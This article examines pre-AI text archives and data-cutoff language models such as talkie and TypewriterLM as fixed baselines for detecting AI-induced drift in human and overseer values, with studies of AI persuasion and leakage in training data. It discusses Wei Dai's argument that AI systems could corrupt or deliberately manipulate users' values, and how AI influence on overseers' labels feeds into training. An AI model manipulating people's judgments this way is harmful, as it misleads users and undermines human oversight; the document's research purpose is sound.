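# Pre-AI text archives and data-cutoff models as fixed reference points for human values

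## What is a frozen reference for human values, and why would anyone want one?

A frozen reference for human values is a record of people's judgments, or a language model built from such records, that dates from before generative AI came into wide use and that nobody has changed since. Someone who suspects that AI has changed people's views of right and wrong needs a fixed reference to compare current views with. The usual dividing line is 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

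The most important people here are overseers, who judge an AI system's behaviour or supply the judgments that developers train it on. An overseer may pick the better of two answers, or check a long piece of work and pass or fail it. Training then pushes the system towards whatever the overseer approved. As the work grows longer and more technical, overseers turn to AI for summaries, criticism and a first opinion, and they also use AI outside work. If this use changes what they find acceptable, the change affects the training of the next system, which they will then consult. We would learn little by asking overseers whether their standards have changed, because they would answer by the standards they hold now.

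Value drift is change over time, from any cause, in what a person or group judges good, right or acceptable. Some of it is ordinary moral change that would have happened without AI, so drift alone doesn't prove damage. The worry is about drift that people neither notice nor choose.

### How far AI suggestions move people

There is decent experimental evidence that the effect is real, at least over short periods. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, and his team had more than 2,500 people write short essays on public questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should vote. Some wrote alone, while others had an auto-complete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). When one participant typed "In my view", the tool finished the sentence with a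 claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment to the US constitution. Afterwards, everyone rated their own position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes).

People who wrote with the biased tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without it. Even participants who accepted none of the suggestions ended up closer to its position. About three-quarters of those who had AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes did not protect them from its influence.

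The scale is four points long, so half a point is an eighth of its range. A shift of that size is modest for one person but much more serious if it moves everybody in the same direction. It came from a brief task with a tool that somebody had deliberately biased. Overseers use assistants for years, usually ones that nobody deliberately biased on the death penalty, so it is hard to say whether half a point is too high or too low an estimate of the effect on overseers.

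In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar shift among 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. The effect can also occur without a writing task. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health topics. An AI summary that stressed benefits or harms shifted attitudes toward the side it stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Support for policies shifted reliably only when the summary stressed harms.

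*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes the experiment closest to an overseer's work. Participants judged whether a group of twelve faces was more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI that was, unknown to them, biased, and could change their own. They changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. Someone who defers to a biased AI in a third of disagreements will produce labels that contain its bias, even though deferring to a second opinion is often sensible. The experiment tested judgments about faces, though, not moral questions.

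Researchers could detect a shift in the opinion experiments because they had kept a comparison group away from the tilted AI. The participants mostly noticed nothing. Outside the laboratory, fewer people each year remain unexposed to AI, and a frozen reference is an attempt to use the past as the comparison group instead. Naaman does something similar for himself by writing down his own thoughts before he turns to a chatbot, so that he knows the idea started with him.

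### Wei Dai's argument

The computer engineer Wei Dai made the general case in 2018, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. Machine-learning systems are known to misjudge inputs unlike the ones they trained on, a problem called distributional shift. They can also produce absurd outputs when given adversarial examples, which are harmless-looking inputs found by deliberate search. Dai saw no reason to think that the human ability to judge good and bad is free of either weakness. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted on the wiki page *Human safety problem*, Dai likened a human being to a badly designed AI, safe only in the sense of "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

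Dai drew two problems from this. An AI that faithfully serves its users could still corrupt their values by accident. It might give them power, or put them in new situations, faster than their moral development could keep up. In trying to find out what they most want, it would in effect be searching for inputs that make their judgment fail. If they asked for a moral argument, it might produce one that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

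The other problem is deliberate manipulation. Dai thought the attacker has the easier job, because an attacker only has to check whether the target now holds the desired view, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a clear way to do that. A person could cut off all outside contact, including with other people, since they may be passing on what some AI told them, but Dai thought this would badly stunt the person's moral development.

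One reader objected that the analogy is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice when they are being tricked. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but doubted that this would hold against much stronger pressure than humans have put on one another so far. Another reader asked how a person's values could be wrong if they are themselves the standard. Dai's admittedly informal reply was that our values probably make sense only within a small region of possible situations and give more or less random answers outside it.

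A frozen reference partly avoids that last dispute because it requires an account only of people's earlier values, not their true ones. It can show a difference without showing that the difference is a mistake. It also addresses only part of Dai's worry. An older judgment is a useful check against slow corruption, but in a situation that nobody had met before 2022, it is no better a guide than a new one, and quite possibly a worse one.

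### Records, models and people

A frozen reference can be either a pre-AI record or a data-cutoff model. A pre-AI record is text, survey answers or preference labels (notes of which of two options someone preferred) that people produced before generative AI was in wide use. A data-cutoff model is a language model trained only on material dated before a chosen day. Unexposed people, meaning living people who have not used AI systems and who stay away from them deliberately or by chance, are a third possible yardstick, but they are not frozen.

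The model needs some explanation. A language model is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training works through an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusts the numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum over all positions $t$ of

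$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The penalty is close to zero if the model gave the true token nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Nobody has to enter a rule that cruelty is wrong. If writers of the period mostly followed the words "It was cruel and" with condemnation, the model can predict their text well only if its numbers reflect that habit. This is how a period's way of writing about right and wrong gets into a model.

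A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers teach it to answer by training it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies. Those samples and ratings also contain judgments from the time they were made. The cutoff is the date after which nothing should have entered the record or the training data. If later information or style gets in anyway, that is temporal leakage. Several data-cutoff models exist, including one called talkie, though how well their cutoffs hold is a separate question.

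Take the question from Naaman's experiment, whether the death penalty should be illegal.

- A survey from 2021 would return the shares of a dated sample who said yes, no and not sure, to the exact wording the pollsters chose. Newspaper columns and court opinions from the same year would add reasons, though only those of people who write columns and court opinions. Nobody can put a follow-up question to any of them.
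- With a data-cutoff model, a researcher could type "The death penalty is" and read off the probabilities of "just" and "wrong". The researcher could also try a case that no pollster had thought of, such as an execution that rests on evidence only a computer has examined. Some number always comes out. It describes text, so a view that filled the newspapers counts for more than one that most people held and few wrote down.
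- Unexposed people would give an answer and their reasons, ask what the question means, and perhaps change their minds halfway through. But they would answer as people of today. Their views include everything that has happened since 2022, and possibly some spillover, the influence of AI that reaches non-users through other people, media and institutions.

Suppose the old survey averages 2.6 on Naaman's scale and today's overseers average 3.0, a gap about as large as the one the biased tool produced. This would show that opinion had moved, but not whether the cause was AI, a court ruling or a notorious wrongful execution.

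### The steel comparison

People who collect pre-AI text often compare it to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Steelmakers blow air, or oxygen taken from air, through molten iron. After 1945 the air held traces of radionuclides, unstable atoms such as cobalt-60, and some of them stayed in the metal. Chemistry World's *Low-background steel* describes the resulting steel as "a little bit radioactive". This doesn't matter in a bridge, but an instrument built to count very faint radiation will pick up radiation from its own casing.

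Makers of such instruments therefore sought older metal from scrapped and sunken ships, including the German fleet that its crews scuttled at Scapa Flow in Scotland after the First World War. The need later faded. At its peak, atmospheric testing added about 0.11 millisieverts a year to a natural background dose of 2.40. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, and by 2008 the addition had fallen to 0.005. New steel is now clean enough for nearly all uses, and only the most sensitive equipment still needs older steel.

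According to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025), the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald compared this steel with data from before 2022 in a post of 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, a programmer who later joined the board of the internet company Cloudflare, set up a website named Low-background Steel, which he first mentioned on his blog in June 2025. It links to material that predates the spread of AI-generated content, including a copy of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT's release, the free books of Project Gutenberg and the Arctic Code Vault (a deposit of open-source software in Svalbard). In an online discussion that frontpage reproduces, he explained that he had no particular aversion to AI content and wanted to "keep track of stuff that we know humans made". The collections were therefore chosen for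 their provenance, not for what they contain about values.

Robyn Speer's wordfreq shows what happens to a measurement when no one can tell whether people wrote the text behind it. The software library estimates how often people use words in over 40 languages. It draws on social media, Wikipedia, news, books and web text, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*. Speer ended the data at 2021, and explained in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." Her example was "delve", which ChatGPT used so much more often than people do that the word's overall frequency rose. The web had always contained spam, but it used to be easier to identify and set aside, as *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* points out. Speer also complained that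 collecting text had become suspect because most of those who now do it are training generative AI.

Counting words is about the simplest thing one can do with text. If Speer could no longer tell how often people write "delve", it will be even harder to tell from the open web how often they approve of something. If someone picks the word up from a chatbot and keeps using it, it isn't obvious whether a careful count should exclude them, since they are still a human using the word. The same problem arises with opinions people pick up from chatbots.

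### Where the comparison breaks down

A physicist can use a detector to measure how contaminated a piece of steel is, but there is no comparable test for text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which 1,501 British adults expressed their views on political proposals. An AI model turned each person's rating, notes or paragraph into a new paragraph, which the person was asked to edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the text only 23% of the time, and the median edited version scored 0.96 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. An AI worded the resulting paragraphs, but people approved them as their own views, so it is unclear whether they count as human text.

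AI can influence a text even when a person types every word. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on logs of 1,291 writing sessions, describes people who stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead assess and elaborate on the assistant's. The views of Naaman's participants shifted even when they rejected every suggestion, and nobody could reliably tell from their essays which sentences they would have written anyway. Collectors of pre-AI text therefore rely on dates. One commenter in the discussion of Graham-Cumming's site wished that somebody had started cryptographically timestamping all available data around 2015.

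Ordinary new steel became usable again after governments stopped testing bombs in the air and the cobalt decayed. But AI writing continues, and text does not lose its AI influence with age, so the supply of text that we can be sure predates AI is roughly fixed.

A steel plate from a ship that sank in 1919 shields a detector as well today as it ever did, but a moral judgment from 2021 can become outdated, because whoever made it had not seen the trials, rulings and arguments since. On some questions, such as whether an AI agent may sign a contract without asking its owner, there may be no judgment from 2021 at all. "Uncontaminated" also means less for text than for metal. Writing from before 2022 is largely free of AI's influence, but it still carries the propaganda, advertising and prejudice of its time.

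## What do pre-AI records of human judgment contain, and how clean are they?

Pre-AI records include what people chose to publish and how they answered surveys. Published writing gives reasons but favours the views of people who write, while surveys also reach people who had never thought about the question before being asked.

### Books, newspapers and the web

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes, about 242 billion tokens, that Google scanned from Harvard Library. A classifier the team trained put 13% of the whole scanned collection under law and 12% under philosophy, psychology and religion, so it includes plenty of writing about punishment and sin. About 60% of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920. Copyright keeps most later books out of public collections, since in the United States it can still cover anything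 published from 1931 on. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from the collection about Victorian views of hanging, but they would need other sources for views from 2021.

Its compilers warn users about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the text. In a frozen reference, these attitudes are part of the evidence, and deleting them would make the century look kinder than it was.

Old newspapers add editorials, readers' letters and trial reports. The Library of Congress has put more than 20 million newspaper pages online as Chronicling America. For the years just before ChatGPT, the main source is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has saved copies of public web pages since 2008. Its crawls average 2.7 billion captures each and include forum quarrels, campaign sites, sermons and a lot of advertising.

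The Wikipedia copy that Graham-Cumming's site links to dates from August 2022. Wikipedia requires editors to describe disputes without taking sides, so its article on capital punishment contains arguments and laws but few explicit verdicts. The editors' values show less obviously, through choices such as which objections they thought worth a paragraph.

### Surveys, verdicts and preference labels

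George Gallup's polling organisation asked Americans about the death penalty for murder in 1936, and roughly six in ten were in favour. Its early interviewers filled quotas that matched voters more closely than the whole population, and they spoke to too few women, black Americans and Southerners. The General Social Survey, run by NORC at the University of Chicago since 1972, uses random samples and repeats many questions in the same words. It asks whether people favour the death penalty for murder, and whether sex before marriage is always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. Its results from the last years before ChatGPT are harder to compare with earlier ones, because the pandemic moved the 2021 round from face-to-face interviews to mostly web forms, and people may answer a form differently from an interviewer in their home.

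The World Values Survey covers more of the world, with more than 60 countries in its seventh wave, conducted mostly from 2017 to 2022. Respondents rated acts such as taking a bribe, abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The survey is about the closest thing there is to a dated table of moral opinion across countries, but it covers only a couple of dozen acts and does not record respondents' reasons.

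Researchers have also collected verdicts on particular cases. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) gathered about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories, through a website that asked whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Participants were self-selected, and those who gave their details were mostly young, male and educated. The cases are also very stylised, with only two outcomes and no way to reject both.

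*Scruples* (2021), by Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi, draws on messier material, with 32,000 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where members describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong, and 625,000 judgments from other members. The judgments are partly answers, because someone asked the question, and partly publications, because members chose whether to reply and did so in public, where others vote on replies.

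Preference labels are the records closest to what overseers do. In 2020 OpenAI released about 65,000 comparisons in which people picked the better of two summaries. In April 2022 the AI company Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons between replies of a chat assistant, which paid workers had judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. These labels predate ChatGPT, but the people who made them had already been exposed to AI, since they spent their working days talking to a language model when hardly anyone else could. There were also few of them (OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors), and they followed the company's written instructions, so a label from 2022 partly reflects what a company asked for.

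### Machine text before ChatGPT

Free machine translation has been online since 1997, and a good deal of its output was on the web long before 2022. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied sentences from web crawls of December 2017 to February 2020 that earlier researchers had matched as translations of each other. They grouped each sentence with its translations, so a sentence with versions in nine other languages formed a group of ten. Of the 6.4 billion translated sentences, in 90 languages, 57% belonged to groups of three or more languages. Only 9.4% of English sentences in the crawls had a translation, so the 57% does not apply to the web as a whole. Quality fell as groups grew, and translations in groups of eight or more languages scored about six points lower on an automatic quality scale than those in pairs, which suggests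 that machines had produced the translations in the larger groups.

Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic and found that conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of those with a single translation but 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more languages. When Thompson and colleagues looked up a sample, most came from low-quality articles on topics like deciding to be happy, probably written in English to earn advertising money and then translated in bulk. Such translations form a large part of all web text in less well-resourced languages. A study of a small language community's values based on its web pages from 2019 would therefore partly measure what an English-language content mill expected people to click on.

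Other automatically generated text matters less for values, because a sentence about a town's population, for example, contains hardly any moral judgment. In 2002 a program called Rambot turned census tables into roughly 30,000 English Wikipedia articles about American towns, and a Swedish physicist's bot later wrote most of the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

The best evidence suggests that earlier language models added very little text to public web pages, though nobody knows how much. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and opened GPT-3 to selected customers in 2020. By March 2021, according to the company, GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day through about 300 applications. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI-text detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages picked at random from crawls of 2019 to 2021,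 and it flagged two. The detector may be worse at recognising text from old models than from new ones, so the true number could be higher.

One paper ends its clean period in January 2022, when the GPT-3.5 models began to circulate, rather than at ChatGPT's release that November. A careful collector would probably do the same, even though it means giving up eleven months of text.

Ranking algorithms also influenced how people formed and phrased the judgments in pre-AI records, and no detector could find this influence. Well before 2022, search engines and social media feeds used these algorithms to choose what people read, and people learned to write what the algorithms and their audiences rewarded. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (William Brady and colleagues, 2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users over 12.7 million tweets and found that users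 who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage went on to express more of it.

### How much of the newer web AI has written

Several recent estimates of AI-generated text measure different things. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, drew monthly samples of newly published English pages from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of websites. They ran a Pangram AI-text detector on the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

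Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English pages of any age from a July 2026 crawl and found signs of AI in 10%. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. This figure is not directly comparable with the similar Internet Archive result, because it covers everything published since November 2022 rather than a single month's new pages. According to the methodology that Pew Research Center published with the essay, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those are not a random subset.

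The highest figure comes from Graphite, a search-optimisation firm, which estimated that 49.9% of new English articles in the first quarter of 2026 were mainly AI-generated, according to Search Engine Journal. Its study, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, used 55,400 pages from Common Crawl and kept only dated articles and lists of at least 100 words. A high figure is unsurprising because these are the kinds of pages people use AI to mass-produce.

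Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough attempt, with 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, and that the share has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. They also did most to correct for the detectors' mistakes. The basic idea fits in one line. If a share $\theta$ of pages really contains AI text, and a detector catches a fraction $s$ of those while wrongly flagging a fraction $q$ of human pages, the share it flags is

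$$f = \theta s + (1-\theta)q, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{f-q}{s-q}.$$

The main detector, an open Pangram model, caught about 73% of fully AI-written English texts from collections it had not trained on, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. If it flags 25% of such pages, the formula gives a true share of about 30%. The full model makes this correction separately for combinations of language, page length, type of site and how widely other sites link to it, and includes the uncertainty about $s$ and $q$ in the result.

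They could measure $q$ only because old crawls exist, since any flag on a page from 2019 is almost certainly a mistake. The crawls therefore already serve as a fixed reference, though for style rather than values. Mistakes were far more common than laboratory tests had suggested. The detector's false-alarm rate was 1% on benchmark texts but 28.5% on real pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

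The catch rate $s$ is harder to estimate because nobody has a labelled sample of AI text from the web. On test collections it ranged from 66% to 100% for English, but was only 36% for other languages. A second, independent detector was nearly useless on web pages, with $s-q$ close to zero, so the 24% figure depends heavily on one company's product, Pangram. The Internet Archive and Pew results also depend on Pangram, so the agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks.

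The studies don't always agree. For English-only pages in August 2026, the corrected estimate is 33%, more than three times Pew's 10% from the same archive a month earlier. Pew reports the share of pages flagged, without correcting for detection errors. If we put its 10% and its false-alarm rate of about 1% into the formula with $s$ at 73%, we get roughly 13%. Pew's threshold also seems to have been stricter, which would mean more missed text and a higher true figure, and its sample included very short pages. I don't expect these differences to resolve the disagreement, so a fair estimate is that between a tenth and a third of English pages now contain AI text.

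Filtering would not remove all the AI text. If 33% of pages contain AI text, and a filter catches 73% of those and wrongly discards 4.5% of human pages, about 12% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. Dolezal and colleagues found that pages the detector classed as AI scored 0.70 on a measure of positive sentiment, against 0.34 for the others, and were more alike in meaning. Values inferred from such a mixture would therefore probably look too cheerful and too uniform.

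Government and university sites are cleaner, with AI writing affecting about 6% of pages, compared with 29.5% on .com addresses, but few people discuss right and wrong on government sites. It is also often impossible to tell whether a particular text was written with AI. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Proof that the story existed in 2018 would have largely settled the question.

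### Who is missing

A record free of AI text can still leave out most of humanity. English, German and French make up three-quarters of the text in the Harvard collection. Cargnelutti and colleagues detected 379 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages in it, but only 230 of those have more than a million tokens, the length of four or five average volumes.

By common estimates, about one adult in eight worldwide could read and write in 1820, and most people of any period, literate or not, never published anything. Before the Civil War, several Southern US states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, so what was printed there about slavery comes overwhelmingly from people who were not enslaved. Much of what libraries hold about colonised peoples likewise comes from administrators, missionaries and travellers. *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood,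 Bamman and Lee, 2018) found that women wrote about half of fiction titles around 1850 but only about a quarter a century later.

The mix of books changes as well. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds, 2015) examined the word counts that Google published from its scanned books, which many researchers had used to trace cultural change. The corpus works like a library with one copy of each title, so a popular novel counts no more than an obscure monograph. The paper compared word frequencies between decades and found that scientific and technical writing made up a growing share of the English corpus over the twentieth century. For example, "Figure" with a capital F became much more frequent because of captions. If "sin" becomes rarer in such a corpus, the reason may be that the corpus contains more scientific writing, rather than that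 people wrote less about religion. Even the first version of Google's fiction corpus had this problem.

Surveys are the best way to record the views of people who cannot read, since an interviewer can ask the questions aloud. But good surveys began only in the 1930s, and much later in most countries. Statisticians can give extra weight to groups with too few members in a sample, but only if some members of those groups left records.

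### Proving that a file is old

To rely on an old record, overseers need to know that nobody has secretly edited it. The basic tool for checking this is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. One standard function, SHA-256, produces a string of 64 digits and letters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the string begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to change a file and keep its SHA-256 hash the same.

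Suppose a library downloaded the August 2022 Wikipedia copy and wanted people in 2026 to be able to trust it.

1. On 1 September 2022 the library computes the file's hash, $h_1$, and sends it to a timestamping service. The file itself stays at home.
2. The service has received three other hashes that hour. It joins them in pairs, hashes each pair, and hashes the two results together: $r = H(H(h_1 \| h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \| h_4))$, where $H$ is SHA-256 and $\|$ means writing one string after the other.
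3. The service puts $r$ into a Bitcoin transaction. The transaction ends up in a block that carries a time, and thousands of computers around the world keep copies of that block. The library stores $h_2$ and $H(h_3 \| h_4)$ with its file.
4. In 2026 an auditor hashes the file again, combines the result with the two stored strings and compares the outcome with the $r$ in the public block. If they match, this exact file existed by 1 September 2022, give or take a couple of hours.

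With a million files, each needs only about 20 stored strings, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. In May 2017 the programmer Peter Todd used this method to timestamp some 750 million files from the Internet Archive with one Bitcoin transaction, which partly grants the wish of the commenter on Graham-Cumming's site. The idea also works without Bitcoin. From 1995 the company Surety printed a hash every week in the *New York Times*, and no forger could alter every copy held in libraries.

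A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, not who wrote the text or whether a person wrote it. A dishonest archivist could also timestamp ten versions of a file and later produce whichever one suits them. Nobody can timestamp a file retroactively, since a hash taken today of a file from 2021 proves only that the file exists today.

Nobody made timestamps for most pre-2022 material, so we have to rely on independent copies. If the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia), a mirror site abroad and a university's backup tape all hold the same bytes, a forger would have had to tamper with all three. Printed books have this protection without anyone planning it.

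### Publishers are shutting out the Internet Archive

Independent copies of the web are becoming harder to make. Many publishers fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the Internet Archive instead of paying for them, and they have started to block its crawlers. Reddit barred the Archive's Wayback Machine, the public collection of saved web pages, in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that 241 sites, including the *New York Times* and *USA Today*, denied the Archive access by April 2026. In May, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) added papers from the McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing chains. European media also restrict the Archive, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. These counts exaggerate the number of separate decisions to block. In one count quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers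 Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, USA Today Co. owned 87% of the blocking sites.

Most of the publisher's papers block the Internet Archive through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to skip. This prevents new copies but leaves the old ones available, including those from 2021. For the *Des Moines Register*, however, the Wayback Machine shows only a notice that the address has been excluded, so saved pages from before 2022 are hidden too. The publisher may still have its own archive, but then nobody outside can check whether it has revised a story since.

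Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, considers the publishers' reasoning "unfounded", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. The Archive already slows bulk downloads and prevents them for some sites, and the *Guardian* worked out its restrictions with the Archive instead of imposing a hard block. But limits on bulk downloads also apply to a researcher who wants a million news pages from 2021 to train a data-cutoff model.

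## How is a data-cutoff model built, and does its cutoff hold?

Data-cutoff models go through the same steps as other language models, and material from after the cutoff can get in at every step. Two models are documented well enough to follow the whole process. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a cutoff at the end of 1930. Two months later, *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presented TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff.

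### Collecting dated text

talkie's training text comes to 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its makers stopped at the end of 1930 because of US copyright. Luo and colleagues stopped at the last full year before the First World War and ended up with 54 billion tokens. Almost 98% of that comes from the Harvard Library scans. The small remainder adds other kinds of language, such as parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and trial proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

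A cutoff fixes only the latest date of a model's training text. TypewriterLM's text begins in 1700 and is concentrated in the nineteenth century, while talkie's covers about a hundred years. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent the past, including how well they write in the style of a given decade. It reports that talkie was only modestly good at this and tended to sound more modern than a random nineteenth-century passage, probably because more books survive from the later decades. Training on old text doesn't by itself teach a model to tell the decades apart, so a moral judgment from talkie blends the views of several generations rather than representing those of 1930.

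Training several models the same way with different cutoffs can help narrow the period down. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes the approach behind Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models. The five versions have cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. If the 1929 version answers a question differently from the 1913 version, the likely reasons are the sixteen extra years of text and random variation in training.

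All this depends on the dates being right. In an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), a reader who had found many wrong dates in Google Books asked how anyone could trust such a corpus. Göttlich shared the worry. His team drops documents whose dates are marked as uncertain in the source, and uses the latest date when several are possible. This discards some good text, but for a frozen reference that does less harm than admitting text written after the cutoff.

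Many old books have no date. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, set out to train a model on Chinese text from before 1840, the conventional start of modern Chinese history. The open collections of pre-modern Chinese books give at best a dynasty, so Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty that its opening lines seemed to mention. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Text from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, made up only about 1.5% of the resulting corpus, yet the name of a reign that began in 1875 occurred 2,633 times.

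For the second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 sort 9,643 books using their title, category, length and first 160 characters. Claude supplied only labels, so none of its wording entered the training text. Liu then deleted passages with obvious signs of later writing, which left 12,262 books and 1.28 billion characters for a model with 983 million parameters.

After the cleaning, a search for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used still found at least four whole books that may date from after 1840, fifteen notes by Japanese copyists and editors from between 1841 and 1928, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Searching again for the words that the rules had deleted would have missed all of this material.

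### Transcription

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's text had to come from paper. Libraries digitize printed text with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into letters. Conventional OCR performs poorly on complicated layouts and bad scans, and in one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* it turned "emerald green colour" into nearly random characters.

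To measure the damage, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same historical texts. For a given amount of computing, models trained on conventional OCR learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Simple rules that find and repair typical errors raised this to about 70%.

Newer OCR systems, which use an AI model to read the page, make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts. These insertions are worse for a frozen reference than garbled words, because they read fluently and a reader can't see that they were never on the page. The talkie team is therefore building its own OCR system for historical text.

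Luo and colleagues instead kept only the Harvard books with the best OCR scores, then dropped paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters. This gives cleaner text, but it probably removed cheap and badly printed books first, along with the opinions in them. Liu's Chinese corpus uses modern transcriptions, in which twentieth-century editors added the punctuation and paragraph breaks, so the 1840 cutoff applies only to the words.

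### Filtering out later material

An old book can contain new text, such as an editor's introduction or a later footnote, and a modern book can have an old date in the catalogue. Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for short runs of words typical of later writing and used it to remove suspicious documents, but it missed some. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. A sample answer from talkie names Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists three laws, two of them with the wrong year. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

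Scanned books also contain later text added by the libraries and companies that handled them. Luo and colleagues report that an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". They removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details from their own corpus.

Even so, when asked what year the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, TypewriterLM answered 1918. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a probable source, *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. They filtered texts by catalogue date, which is the year of printing for a single book but can be the year of the first volume for a series. An earlier version of TypewriterLM could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which has appeared since 1789. Legislative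 proceedings are full of value judgments, so a leak from them could harm a frozen reference more than a few leaked facts about minerals.

### Pretraining

Once the text is filtered, the model learns to predict the next token in the usual way. Luo and colleagues first trained a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because an existing one would have brought in a modern vocabulary. They then trained the model on their 54 billion tokens for about 2.6 passes. Repetition helps when no more text is available, but it can't add views that nobody wrote down.

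Data-cutoff models usually do worse than modern ones on standard tests, and their errors can easily be mistaken for the beliefs of the period. Levine and colleagues therefore trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on average. Removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The team suspects that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain the rest of the gap.

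The style of a test's wording also affects a model's score. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to an everyday scene. They took 2,048 scenes that would have made sense before 1800 and rewrote them in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 48% to 41%. Researchers who put moral questions in modern English to a model trained on old text may likewise get worse answers than the model could give.

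### Post-training

Training a base model to answer questions requires sample questions and answers. Existing collections come from recent annotators and AI models, so they contain modern knowledge and manners.

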